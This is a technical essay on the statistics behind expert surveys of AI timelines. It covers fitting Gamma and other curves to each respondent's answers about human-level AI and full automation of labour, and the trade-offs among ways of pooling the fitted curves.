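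The fit is unaffected by a "never" answer, whatever large number replaces it. Under the other measures of error, that number would matter a great deal. If error were measured in years, a value of 100,000,000 would outweigh the two real answers. Under log loss, the curve would have to leave a sizeable chance of HLMI arriving after year 100,000,000, which would make it so flat that it missed both real points badly. An analyst who adopts log loss therefore can't assume that replacing "never" with a large number is still harmless.

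Such answers were also very rare. Adamczewski reports that in 2023 the *mean* answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 457,000 years. Four entries of 100,000,000 among the 875 people who gave years would produce that mean. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, which rules out even one such entry. So it seems that four of the 875 thought the probability of HLMI would never reach 90%, and none thought it would never reach 50%. For FAOL, the means suggest about two "never" answers at 10%, three at 50% and four at 90%, among just under 400 people.

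Judging by the numbers for FAOL, about one person gave a mixed answer, with a real year for 10% and "never" for the rest. In that case, the number of years used to code "never" does affect the curve. Suppose the real answer is 30 years. The two "never" points put 50% and 90% at the same date, and the best compromise is 70%. The fitted curve passes through 10% at year 30 and 70% at the placeholder date, so it is extremely flat if that date is far away. With a placeholder of 100,000,000 years, the curve gives 9% at year 10 and 12% at year 100, while with 5,000 years it gives 6% and 16%. The first curve also gives a 6% chance of FAOL within the first year, which the respondent surely didn't intend. But differences of a few percentage points for one person in several hundred have almost no effect on the average.

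*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) also fitted Gamma curves by least squares, but treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and excluded it. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer, and all 15 did so for the two most demanding scenarios, in which AI can do 99% of the tasks that people are paid for. For those scenarios, the exclusion removes about 9% of the sample, all sceptics whom ESPAI's rule would have kept.

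Neither approach can represent a belief that the milestone might never arrive, because every Gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this limitation partly explains why their aggregate curve is so steep, and they advise readers to keep it in mind when interpreting the curve far into the future.

### Answers that leave the curve undetermined

A curve can also fit all three points well and still be nearly arbitrary where it matters. Consider again the sceptic who gives FAOL a 1% chance within 10 years, 3% within 20 and 10% within 50. Her answers cover only the bottom tenth of her curve, and Gamma curves that agree there can differ enormously higher up:

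| k | Probability by year 10 | By year 20 | By year 50 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 4.1% | 10% | 329 |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 10% | 202 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10% | 158 |

Least squares gives a curve close to the middle row. But the other two differ from her answers by little more than one percentage point, and people who answer in round numbers don't mean them that precisely. If she had written 2%, 4% and 10%, her fitted median would have moved from around year 200 to beyond year 300.

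If a respondent enters 0% for all three periods, there is no unique best fit, because any curve that stays near zero until the last date fits about equally well. Gamma curves with $k=10$ and $\theta=17$ and with $k=2$ and $\theta=1{,}100$ both give only 0.1% by year 50, but the first reaches 50% at about year 163 and the second around year 1,850. The respondent's fitted curve depends on where the search started and when it stopped. Three answers of 100% cause the same problem, since the curve must be close to 100% by year 10 but could have its median at year 1 or year 7.

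Three equal answers strictly between 0% and 100%, such as 30%, 30% and 30%, have no best fit. The search can always reduce $S$ a little more by making $k$ smaller and $\theta$ larger, which brings the curve closer to a flat line at 30%. This line summarizes the answers fairly well from year 10 onwards, but it makes no sense before then because it is already near 30% in the first few weeks.

These cases have little effect on the published 50% year for HLMI, which is 24 years after the survey. The fixed-years question covers the first 40 years, so a person who answered 0% for all three periods has a curve near zero at year 24, whatever its shape after year 40.

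FAOL is different because its 50% year is 93 years out and the questions stop at year 50. In Adamczewski's table of the raw 2023 answers, the 15th percentile for the probability of FAOL within 50 years is 0%. At least about 15% of the fixed-years half therefore gave zero for every period, which is roughly 7.5% of everyone who answered the FAOL question. These people's curves could have almost any value between 0% and 100% at year 93 and still match their answers, so the aggregate for that year could differ by up to 7.5 percentage points. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the original method, the FAOL curve rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, about half a point a year. At that rate, a difference of 7.5 points would move the 50% year by about 15 years. A search that treats all these people alike would probably give a result between the extremes, but the exact result depends on the numerical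 routine and can't be checked against any answer in the survey.

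## Other curves for the same three points

Some of these difficulties come from using the Gamma family and disappear with another curve, but no family can remove those that come from having only three answers. Fitting different curves to the same answers can distinguish the two.

### Lognormal and Weibull curves

The lognormal and the Weibull distributions have two parameters, like the Gamma, so they usually can't match three points exactly either. A lognormal forecast assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution:

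$$F(t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution, $e^{\mu}$ is the median year, and $\sigma$ sets the spread. For any lognormal, the ratio of the 90% year to the 50% year equals the ratio of the 50% year to the 10% year. A lognormal can therefore match 10, 30 and 90 years exactly, which no Gamma curve can. But it fits the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years less well, since a lognormal through 5 and 20 would put the 90% year at 80.

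The Weibull distribution has the CDF

$$F(t)=1-e^{-(t/\lambda)^{c}}$$

with a scale $\lambda$ in years and a shape $c$. It suits some typical answers very well. In Adamczewski's table of the raw 2023 data, the median answers for FAOL are 40, 70 and 100 years, and a Weibull curve with $c\approx3.4$ passes through all three.

Beyond the stated points, the families assume different chances that the milestone will arrive in the next year if it hasn't arrived yet. Under a Gamma curve with $k$ above 1, this chance rises and then levels off. Under a Weibull curve with $c$ above 1, it keeps rising, so a very late arrival is almost impossible. Under a lognormal curve, it eventually falls towards zero, which leaves more probability for the distant future.

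Adamczewski accepts that theory can sometimes justify overriding an expert's answers. For example, if experts think of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, an analyst might impose a normal distribution. A lognormal would need a similar argument that the quantity is the product of many factors. It isn't obvious that anyone thinks about HLMI in either of these ways.

### Families with a third parameter

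A distribution with three parameters isn't guaranteed to match three points exactly. The generalized Gamma distribution has three parameters and describes a Gamma-distributed quantity raised to a power. It includes the ordinary Gamma and the Weibull as special cases. After many trials, Adamczewski concluded that it can't match every set of three points, though he had no proof and asked readers to send one.

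The ratios in the previous section show that, for every Gamma curve, the 50% year divided by the 10% year is larger than the 90% year divided by the 50% year. Raising the waiting time to a positive power raises both ratios to that power, so the first stays larger. No curve made this way can match 10, 20 and 100 years, where the ratios are 2 and 5. Some software also allows negative powers, which make the second ratio larger. The family can then match 10, 20 and 100 years, but not a forecast as lopsided as 10, 15 and 100.

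Quantile-parameterized distributions avoid the search for parameters altogether. They give time as a function of probability, and the analyst calculates the coefficients directly from the stated points. The best-known family is the metalog, which Tom Keelin introduced in 2016. Its three-term version for positive times is

$$\ln t=a_1+a_2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+a_3\,(p-0.5)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Three points give three linear equations for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, so the curve passes through every point. For 10, 20 and 100 years, the solution is about 3.00, 0.524 and 0.521. The formula fails when the answers are extremely lopsided, such as 10, 12 and 100 years, because part of the curve would run backwards in time as the probability rises.

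A more serious problem for ESPAI is that $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is infinite at 0% and 100%. The median probability for FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of the fixed-years respondents gave an answer that the metalog can't use. An analyst would have to replace those zeros with some small number, and the choice would affect the curve.

### Interpolation

Monotone interpolation joins the points in order with a curve that never falls. The simplest version draws straight lines, starting at 0% in year 0. Smoother versions use cubic pieces and limit their slopes so that none dips. Both kinds always match the answers exactly, including zeros and repeated values, but they stop at the last point, so the analyst needs a separate rule for later years.

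For the respondent who said 10, 20 and 100 years, one could extend the last straight line, which would make HLMI certain by year 120. The table instead assumes a constant yearly chance after year 100. Between years 20 and 100, the probability that HLMI hasn't arrived falls from 50% to 10%, or by about 2% of its value each year, and the table continues that rate. The Weibull, Gamma and lognormal curves minimise squared error in probabilities.

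| Curve | 90% year | Not arrived by year 50 | By year 100 | By year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 100 | | 10% | |
| Weibull | 31 | 0.02% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Gamma | 35 | 1.3% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |
| Lognormal | 42 | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.003% |
| Metalog | 100 | 21% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Straight lines | 100 | 35% | 10% | 1.3% |

All five curves reach 10% around year 10 and 50% around year 20. Three of them aren't flexible enough to fit the long tail as well, although the lognormal comes closer than the other two. The last two curves match all three of her points but differ by 14 percentage points at year 50, because she gave no probabilities for the eighty years between her second and third points.

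Adamczewski's own solution, which he calls "flexible distributions", also uses interpolation. These curves always pass through the stated points, for any number of points, and keep a simple, smooth shape. The user can give them a lower bound, an upper bound, both or neither. He developed them over several years for this kind of problem. He knows of no standard three-parameter family that can match every possible set of three points.

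He hasn't published the full construction, which is proprietary. Anyone can try the curves on his website, MakeDistribution, and the public code for the ESPAI analysis includes a stored copy of every fitted curve. Other researchers can therefore reproduce his aggregate, but they can't check how the software drew the curve between two points or beyond the last one. A published method such as monotone cubic interpolation would be easier to check, but it would require stating a rule for the tail.

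Fitting every point exactly isn't always better, because people answer in round numbers, and an exact curve fits the rounding too. Someone who writes 100 years might as easily have written 80. But in the worst cases the Gamma curves miss the points by far more than rounding could explain, so Adamczewski's preference for exact curves seems right for individual forecasts. For the aggregate, he found that the choice of curve family made very little difference.

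### Dates beyond the last question

The choice of curve matters little for HLMI, whose 50% year falls within the period that the questions covered. In the raw 2023 data, respondents in the fixed-years half gave an average probability of 34.7% for year 20 and 54.6% for year 40. Joining each person's answers with straight lines and averaging them gives the same result as joining the averages, and that line crosses 50% at about year 35. The Gamma fits give year 34.

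No such check is possible for FAOL. The averages for the fixed-years half were 6% for year 10, 12% for year 20 and 25% for year 50. By year 93, when the published curve reaches 50%, the group's average could in principle be anywhere from 25% to 100% without contradicting a single answer. Since this group is half of the sample, the answers alone leave a range of about 38 percentage points for the aggregate in that year. The curves narrow the range to a single number, but the respondents didn't supply the information that does so. (The other half stated years for 50% and 90%, so many of their answers do reach that far.)

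The sceptic who put FAOL at 1%, 3% and 10% shows what the families do with this freedom. Her last answer is an ordinary one, since 10% was also the median answer for year 50. Each of the following curves comes within about 0.2 percentage points of all three of her answers:

| Curve | By year 93 | By year 200 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 22% | 51% | about 195 |
| Gamma | 22% | 49% | about 200 |
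| Lognormal | 19% | 35% | about 360 |

Her median year depends heavily on the curve family, but the average uses the height of her curve at a given date. At year 93 the three heights are still close, and they differ more at later dates. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the original method, the FAOL aggregate reaches 80% in 2843, more than eight centuries after the survey. Nobody in the fixed-years half answered a question about any date after 2073, so the 2843 figure comes largely from the Gamma formula.

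The stability Adamczewski found across curve families is therefore weaker evidence for FAOL than for HLMI. All the curves he tried continue smoothly towards 100%, so they resemble each other whether or not respondents would have continued their forecasts that way. Asking respondents one more question, about year 100, would help more than any choice of family.

The problem also affects the latest round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the December 2024 answers gave a 50% year of 2098 for FAOL, 74 years after the survey and 56 years after the date for HLMI.

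### People who think it may never happen

Every family so far assumes that the milestone will arrive eventually. To drop this assumption, an analyst can give respondent $i$ a probability $q_i$ that it ever arrives and an ordinary curve $G_i(t)$ for the date if it does:

$$F_i(t)=q_i\,G_i(t)$$

The curve then levels off at $q_i$ instead of 100%. Medical statisticians use the same construction for patients who may be cured and never relapse. It can represent the forecast of the person who answered 30% for all three periods, which no ordinary Gamma curve could. Her $q$ is 0.3, and she expects HLMI within ten years if it comes at all.

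These curves enter the average like any others:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,G_i(t)$$

The average levels off at the mean of the $q_i$. Suppose one respondent has B's forecast, with a 50% year of 30, and another expects the same timing if HLMI arrives but gives only a 60% chance that it ever will. Their average levels off at 80%, so it never reaches 90%, and it reaches 50% at year 38 instead of year 30. If the mean of the $q_i$ were below 50%, the average would have no 50% year.

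$q_i$ is hard to estimate. For the sceptic's answers of 1%, 3% and 10%, a curve with $q=0.2$ and a Gamma distribution with $k=2$ and $\theta\approx30$ gives 0.9%, 2.9% and 10%, which is as good a fit as the three curves in the table. But it implies an 80% chance that FAOL will never happen, whereas the others imply that it certainly will. Three answers about the next fifty years aren't enough to show whether someone expects FAOL to come later or never, so a survey has to ask directly how likely it is ever to happen.

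The Forecasting Research Institute asks something close to this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They also estimated the year, assuming that this happens. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability as 80%. On the assumption that it happens, the expert forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave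 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is not the year by which the experts give AGI an even chance. It is the midpoint of the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100. To remove the condition, one multiplies:

$$F(t)=F(2100)\times P(\text{arrival by }t\mid\text{arrival before }2100)$$

Someone who held exactly the median views would give AGI a probability of $0.8\times0.5=40\%$ by 2050 and $0.8\times0.75=60\%$ by 2065. A straight line between those points reaches 50% around 2057. This is only an illustration, because the medians come from separate questions and may not describe any real panelist. But it shows that dropping the condition makes the forecast look about seven years earlier than it is. The heading in the institute's post drops the condition, giving a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the text below restores it.

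A conditional date can also hide changes of opinion. If every panelist lowered the probability of AGI before 2100 from 80% to 40% but kept the same conditional dates, the median conditional year would remain 2050, even though no panelist would still expect AGI this century. A report that quotes the conditional date therefore has to quote the probability too.

The remaining 20% covers futures in which AGI never arrives, arrives after 2100, or exists without most panelists agreeing that it does. Readers have objected before to how the Forecasting Research Institute described this kind of indirect question, which asks what panelists would say. Commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for rewording that earlier result.

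LEAP's milestone is also easier than HLMI. It covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in those occupations, and it can cost up to five times as much as human labour and still qualify. A gap between the LEAP and ESPAI dates therefore can't be attributed to method alone.

The way a survey lets people answer "never" may affect how many do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 3.9% said that AGI can't be achieved. In ESPAI's 2023 data, only about four of the 875 people who gave years for HLMI, or 0.5%, seem to have written "never" even for a 90% chance. The samples and definitions differ, so this is weak evidence, but choosing a listed option is easier than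 typing a word into a box meant for numbers. Neither format records the view of someone who thinks there is, say, a 30% chance that such AI will never arrive.

### Skipping the individual curves

Another method draws one curve through everybody's points without fitting any individual forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* shows such a curve, fitted with LOESS, beside the Gamma aggregate for HLMI. LOESS is a form of local regression that assumes no overall shape.

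LOESS pools all the year-probability pairs, regardless of who gave them. To find the curve's height at year 30, for example, it selects the points nearest to year 30 and gives the closest ones the most weight. It then fits a straight line or a simple curve to them by weighted least squares and takes the height of that fit at year 30. Repeating this for every year produces the whole curve. The analyst chooses how many neighbouring points to include, and including more gives a smoother result.

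LOESS works reasonably well for the fixed-years half, where everyone gives a probability for the same three dates, because near those dates it roughly reproduces the average answer. But in the fixed-probabilities half, respondents choose the dates, so the points near a given year come from an unrepresentative group.

Respondent A from the previous section gave 3, 10 and 23 years, and respondent C gave 32, 101 and 233. By year 100, A's curve is at almost 100% and C's is at 50%, so their average is 75%. But the only point near year 100 is C's, so LOESS would put the curve at about 50% there. At year 3, the average of the two curves is 5%, but the only nearby point is A's 10%. The LOESS curve is therefore too high early on, when only optimists have points, and too low later, when only sceptics do.

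LOESS can also produce a probability that falls in later years, and it can't extend the curve past the last data point. Because it ignores which three points came from the same respondent, it can't show how much respondents' forecasts differ or what the median respondent would say about 2040. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used LOESS only as a visual comparison and took its published dates from the average of the Gamma curves.

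## Averaging the individual curves into a mixture

Once every respondent has a fitted curve, the analyst averages the heights of all $n$ curves at each time $t$:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Statisticians call the result a mixture distribution or a linear opinion pool. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces it back to at least a 1961 paper by Stone. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call it the most common method for combining distributions. ESPAI's analysts therefore followed convention, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted the same kind of curves and took medians instead.

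$\bar F(t)$ is the probability that an arrival date falls by time $t$ if we pick a respondent at random and draw the date from that person's curve. The mixture is therefore the forecast of someone who believes that one of the respondents has the right curve but has no idea which one.

At any date, the mixture's probability lies between the lowest and highest individual probabilities. If every respondent gives 80%, the mixture also gives 80%, even if they relied on independent pieces of evidence that together would justify a higher probability.

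### The mixture of A, B and C

Respondents A, B and C, whose curves all have $k=2$, reach 50% after 10, 30 and 101 years. Their mixture is the average of each column:

| | By year 10 | By year 30 | By year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (θ = 6) | 49.6% | 96.0% | practically 100% |
| B (θ = 18) | 10.7% | 49.6% | 97.5% |
| C (θ = 60) | 1.2% | 9.0% | 49.6% |
| Mixture | 20.5% | 51.5% | 82.4% |

No formula gives the mixture's median directly, so a computer has to search for it. The mixture is at 39.8% in year 20 and 51.5% in year 30, so the median lies between those years. It is at 46.3% in year 25, which narrows the range to years 25 to 30. Continuing to halve the range gives a median of 28.4 years. The same method gives 5.8 years for the 10% point and 147 years for the 90% point.

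The average of several Gamma curves is generally not a Gamma curve. Here the 50% year is 4.9 times the 10% year and the 90% year is 5.2 times the 50% year, and no Gamma curve has ratios that increase in this way. A Gamma curve with the same mean and variance as the mixture would distort the early years most, reaching 10% after about 2 years instead of 6. Analysts therefore have to keep the whole curve instead of summarising an aggregate forecast with a single $k$ and $\theta$.

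The mixture's mean is easier to find than its median because it is the average of the three individual means. Those are 12, 36 and 120 years, so the mixture's mean is 56 years. Averaging the individual medians does not give the mixture's median, since their average is 47 years and the mixture's median is 28.4 years.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

The averaged curve alone can't show how much of its width comes from disagreement, but anyone who has the individual curves can split its variance into two parts. If respondent $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then

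$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first part is the average of the respondents' own variances and measures how unsure they are individually. The second is the variance of their means and measures how far apart their expected dates are.

A Gamma curve has variance $k\theta^2$, which gives 72 for A, 648 for B and 7,200 for C, an average of 2,640. The means of 12, 36 and 120 years have a variance of 2,144. The mixture's variance is the sum of these two figures, 4,784, so its standard deviation is 69 years. Disagreement between the means accounts for 45% of the variance.

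Variance gives great weight to distant dates. C alone accounts for 91% of the average within-person variance, although she is no less certain than A relative to her horizon. In a real survey, a few people with fitted medians of a thousand years or more could determine both the within-person and between-person variance.

Splitting the uncertainty at one date avoids this problem. At a given date the milestone either has arrived or hasn't, and the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is

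$$\bar F(1-\bar F)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(1-F_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\bar F)^2$$

Every term in this sum lies between 0 and 1, so no respondent can dominate it. For A, B and C at year 30, the total is 0.250, of which 0.124 comes from individual uncertainty and 0.126 from disagreement.

In the raw 2023 answers about HLMI, according to Adamczewski, the fixed-years respondents gave an average probability of 34.7% for year 20, with a median of 30%, a 15th percentile of 4% and an 85th percentile of 75%. Reconstructing the distribution from those figures suggests that disagreement accounts for roughly 40% of the total at that date.

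Disagreement matters more for FAOL than for HLMI. When Adamczewski plotted the values of the individual FAOL curves at 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average near the middle matches hardly anyone's forecast. The HLMI curves never split so sharply into two groups.

### A minority controls each tail

The early part of a mixture depends mostly on the respondents who expect the milestone soonest. When the mixture of A, B and C reaches 10%, after 5.8 years, A's curve is at 25%, B's is at 4% and C's is below 1%. A accounts for 84% of the mixture's value at that point. If B and C both doubled their estimates for that year, the mixture would rise by less than two percentage points.

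The mixture reaches 90% at year 147. By then, A and B are almost certain that the milestone has arrived, but C still gives a 30% chance that it hasn't, which accounts for nearly all of the mixture's remaining 10%. Without C, the mixture would reach 90% at about year 54.

In a large survey, a small fraction of respondents can control a tail of the mixture. If 172 of the 1,714 people behind the 2023 HLMI curve were certain of arrival by some date, the mixture would be at least 10% at that date, even if the other 1,542 all answered 0%. Similarly, if slightly more than 10% of respondents are sure that HLMI won't arrive this century, the mixture can't reach 90% this century, however confident the rest are.

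The mixture is wider than most of the forecasts it contains. Adamczewski compared it with the curve of median probabilities for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations. Each time, the mixture was higher at first and lower later, because a minority of high answers raises the average early on and a minority of low answers lowers it in later years.

### The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027

The best-known early-tail result is the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the 2023 survey. The raw answers in Adamczewski's tables suggest that a typical researcher gave a lower probability of HLMI by then.

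Among the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 10% chance was 5 years, so at least half of them put the 10% point in 2028 or later. Among the half given fixed years, the median probability for year 10 was 10%, so at least half of them gave 10% or less for 2033. Their probabilities for 2027 were presumably much smaller.

A minority also raised the average in the fixed-years answers for 2033, where the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. At least 15% of respondents gave a probability of 50% or more, and they contributed at least 7.5 of the 18.3 percentage points. The half who gave the lowest probabilities contributed at most 5 points.

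The 2027 date also depends more on curve fitting than the 2047 date does. The fixed-years questions start at year 10, so for the half of the sample who answered them, the height of the curve in 2027 comes from the shape of a Gamma distribution between year 0 and the first answer. The other half stated a year for 10%, but this is one of the two points that least squares can miss badly.

It is accurate to say that respondents' probabilities of HLMI by 2027 *averaged* 10%, though that figure doesn't describe what most of them expected. The mixture counts the optimists fully, which someone planning for early arrival may want.

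Between the 2016 and 2023 rounds, the 50% year moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% year moved two years later. In the table by Grace and colleagues, the 10% year was 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in the 2022 round and 2027 in the 2023 round.

### Updating the mixture as time passes

The 2016 curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and that year has passed without it. This outcome doesn't discredit the curve, which gave it a 90% chance, but using the curve today requires moving the 10% to later dates.

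Suppose $s$ years have passed without the milestone. The probability that it arrives by a later time $t$ is then

$$\bar F(t\mid \text{not by }s)=\frac{\bar F(t)-\bar F(s)}{1-\bar F(s)}$$

Writing this in terms of the individual curves gives

$$\bar F(t\mid \text{not by }s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\frac{F_i(t)-F_i(s)}{1-F_i(s)},\qquad w_i=\frac{1-F_i(s)}{\sum_{j}\bigl(1-F_j(s)\bigr)}$$

The fraction after $w_i$ is respondent $i$'s own curve, updated for the years that have passed. The respondents no longer count equally, because each person's weight is proportional to $1-F_i(s)$, the probability that person gave to the milestone not having arrived yet.

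A had given this ten-year outcome a probability of 50.4%, B 89.3% and C 98.8%. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives weights of about 21%, 37% and 41%. A loses influence because A thought the outcome less likely than B and C did.

There are two simpler ways to handle the passing years, and both give earlier dates:

| Forecast after ten years | Weights of A, B, C | 50% year | Years still to go |
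|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture, unchanged | 33%, 33%, 33% | 28 | 18 |
| Individual curves updated, equal weights | 33%, 33%, 33% | 32 | 22 |
| Mixture updated by the formula | 21%, 37%, 41% | 41 | 31 |

Leaving the old curve unchanged is clearly wrong, because it still gives a 20.5% chance of arrival in years that have already passed. With the formula, the 50% year becomes 13 years later over a decade, so the wait until that year is slightly longer than it was at the start. This can happen even if the only news is that the milestone has not arrived, because the remaining weight shifts towards people who forecast later arrival.

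The middle row shows what a repeat survey would find if A, B and C changed their forecasts only by removing the years that had passed. Analysts would again weight the three equally, so the two ways of updating give different results. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* considers groups whose members agree on how to interpret new evidence. It shows that, under some technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether members update before or after their forecasts are combined. This pool takes a geometric average of the members' densities and rescales it.

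Even under equal weights, the passage of time alone moves the 50% year later. If that year stays the same from one survey to the next, the forecasts have therefore shifted somewhat towards earlier arrival. The same reasoning applies to the change from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, although the two rounds also had different respondents.

Zhang and colleagues avoided that complication by asking some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. The group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. Three years without HLMI would explain only a small part of a 14-year shift, since few people had expected it that soon. But the panel was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

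The formula also applies to the 2023 forecast. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the updated mixture will reach 50% in the year the original curve reaches $0.1+0.5\times0.9=55\%$. In Adamczewski's reproduction, the original curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Assuming it flattens steadily over that period, it passes 55% between 2050 and 2058.

That range isn't a good forecast for someone writing in 2028, because the only new fact it uses is that HLMI hasn't arrived. Most respondents had expected this, so it is weak evidence about who was right. AI progress since 2023 is much stronger evidence, and it could raise the weight of the optimists if they predicted it better than others did. The formula only corrects an old curve for the passage of time, so a new survey is still needed.

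### Why average probabilities at all?

The mixture has the advantage of preserving disagreement. If half of a group expects HLMI around 2035 and the other half around 2090, the mixture climbs steeply around each date and is nearly flat in between. Averaging the dates would put the forecast in the 2060s, which nobody in the group considers likely. As *Forecast combinations* points out, a mixture can have several peaks, a skewed shape and heavy tails even if every individual forecast is a normal distribution.

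The formula also works with any set of non-negative weights that sum to one, so analysts can count some respondents more than others. Weather forecasters usually estimate the weights from earlier pairs of forecasts and observations, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). Nobody has such a record for HLMI, which can arrive only once, so equal weights are the natural starting point.

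A more technical advantage is that the mixture respects marginalization, which means that it doesn't matter whether analysts merge categories before or after combining the forecasts. Suppose two respondents divide their probability between three periods:

| | Before 2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 | Before 2060 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Respondent 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
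| Average | 35% | 30% | 35% | 65% |

Averaging gives 65% in the last column whether one averages the forecasts of 90% and 40% or adds the averages for the first two periods, 35% and 30%. The logarithmic pool gives 69% if one pools the forecasts for all three periods and then adds the first two results, but 71% if one merges the first two periods before pooling. With three or more possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only rules that always avoid this inconsistency.

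The mixture gives the same answer however analysts divide the timeline, while the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether they update before or after combining. Neither method has both properties, so analysts have to choose. For a survey that publishes probabilities for many dates and periods, consistency across the timeline seems more useful, especially since a new round can replace an old curve instead of updating it.

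### Is the mixture too spread out?

The main objection to the mixture is that when calibrated forecasters disagree, their average is generally too cautious to be calibrated itself. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time.

A small example shows why. Suppose that two experts judge whether various milestones will arrive by some date, and that half of the milestones do. For each milestone, each expert has independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and gives a probability of 80% or 20% accordingly. Both experts are calibrated. When both give 80%, so does their average, but the milestone arrives in

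$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=94\%$$

of those cases. Two independent pieces of evidence justify more confidence than one, and averaging ignores this.

Gneiting and Ranjan test the calibration of whole distributions by measuring the height of the forecast curve at the time the event occurs. For a calibrated forecaster, these heights spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many events, so their variance is 1/12. If the curves are too wide, the heights bunch in the middle and the variance is smaller. They found that averaging tends to widen forecasts, so individual curves of the right width produce a mixture that is too wide.

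The mixture's excess width depends on how much the forecasters disagree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) considers forecasters whose stated uncertainty matches the size of their actual errors. On the paper's measure, their mixture is underconfident by twice the expected disagreement between them. AI researchers disagree a great deal, so the objection would be strong if they were individually calibrated.

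But experts are often overconfident, which makes their individual curves too narrow. Averaging their forecasts can then produce a calibrated one. Suppose the two experts in the example have the same evidence as before but give 94% or 6% instead of 80% or 20%. When both say 94%, their average is 94%, which is now correct. When they disagree, their average is 50%, which is also correct because their evidence cancels out.

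Gneiting and Ranjan offer this as part of the explanation for the mixture's success in practice. *Forecast combinations* likewise cites 2004 work by Hora, which found in theory and in data that a mixture can be better calibrated than its members if they tend to be overconfident. The two errors cancel exactly in the example only because of the numbers chosen. In general, the mixture can still be too wide or too narrow.

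AI researchers seem overconfident about distant dates. In the FAOL data, one large group is nearly certain that full automation will have arrived by 2100 and another is nearly certain that it won't have, so one of them must be badly wrong. Both groups are mostly judging the same published research, which makes it less likely that each has strong evidence the other lacks. Some of their certainty may come from the curve fitting, though, since the fixed-years questions stop at 2073.

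## Other ways to combine the curves

An analyst who finds the mixture too wide, or doesn't want a minority of respondents to control its tails, can combine the same individual curves differently. Adamczewski divides the methods into two groups. Vertical methods combine the probabilities that respondents give for a fixed year, while horizontal methods combine the years in which their curves reach a fixed probability. Both kinds can use the mean, the median or some other summary.

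He rates the effect of this choice on the aggregate curve as high, unlike that of the curve family. Respondents A, B and C, who reach 50% after 10, 30 and 101 years, show how far the results can differ:

| Rule | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Probability by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 5.8 | 28.4 | 147 | 51.5% |
| Pointwise median | 10 | 30 | 70 | 49.6% |
| Quantile averaging | 14.9 | 47.0 | 108.9 | 29.0% |
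| Geometric mean of odds | 9.9 | 27 | 53 | 57.0% |
| The same, extremized (a = 2) | 17 | 27 | 39 | 64% |
| Logarithmic pool of the densities | 6.7 | 21 | 49 | 69% |
| Median parameters | 10 | 30 | 70 | 49.6% |

### The pointwise median

The pointwise median is the middle one of the individual probabilities at each date:

$$F_{\text{med}}(t)=\operatorname{median}\{F_1(t),\ldots,F_n(t)\}$$

B's curve always lies between the other two, so the median here is B's curve. In a real survey the curves cross, and the median switches from one person's curve to another's.

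Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had no proof. For an odd number of respondents, the proof is short. With five respondents, for example, the median probability for year $t$ is at least $p$ exactly when at least three people give a probability of $p$ or more. Those are the people whose curves reach $p$ by year $t$, so the median year for probability $p$ is also $t$ or earlier.

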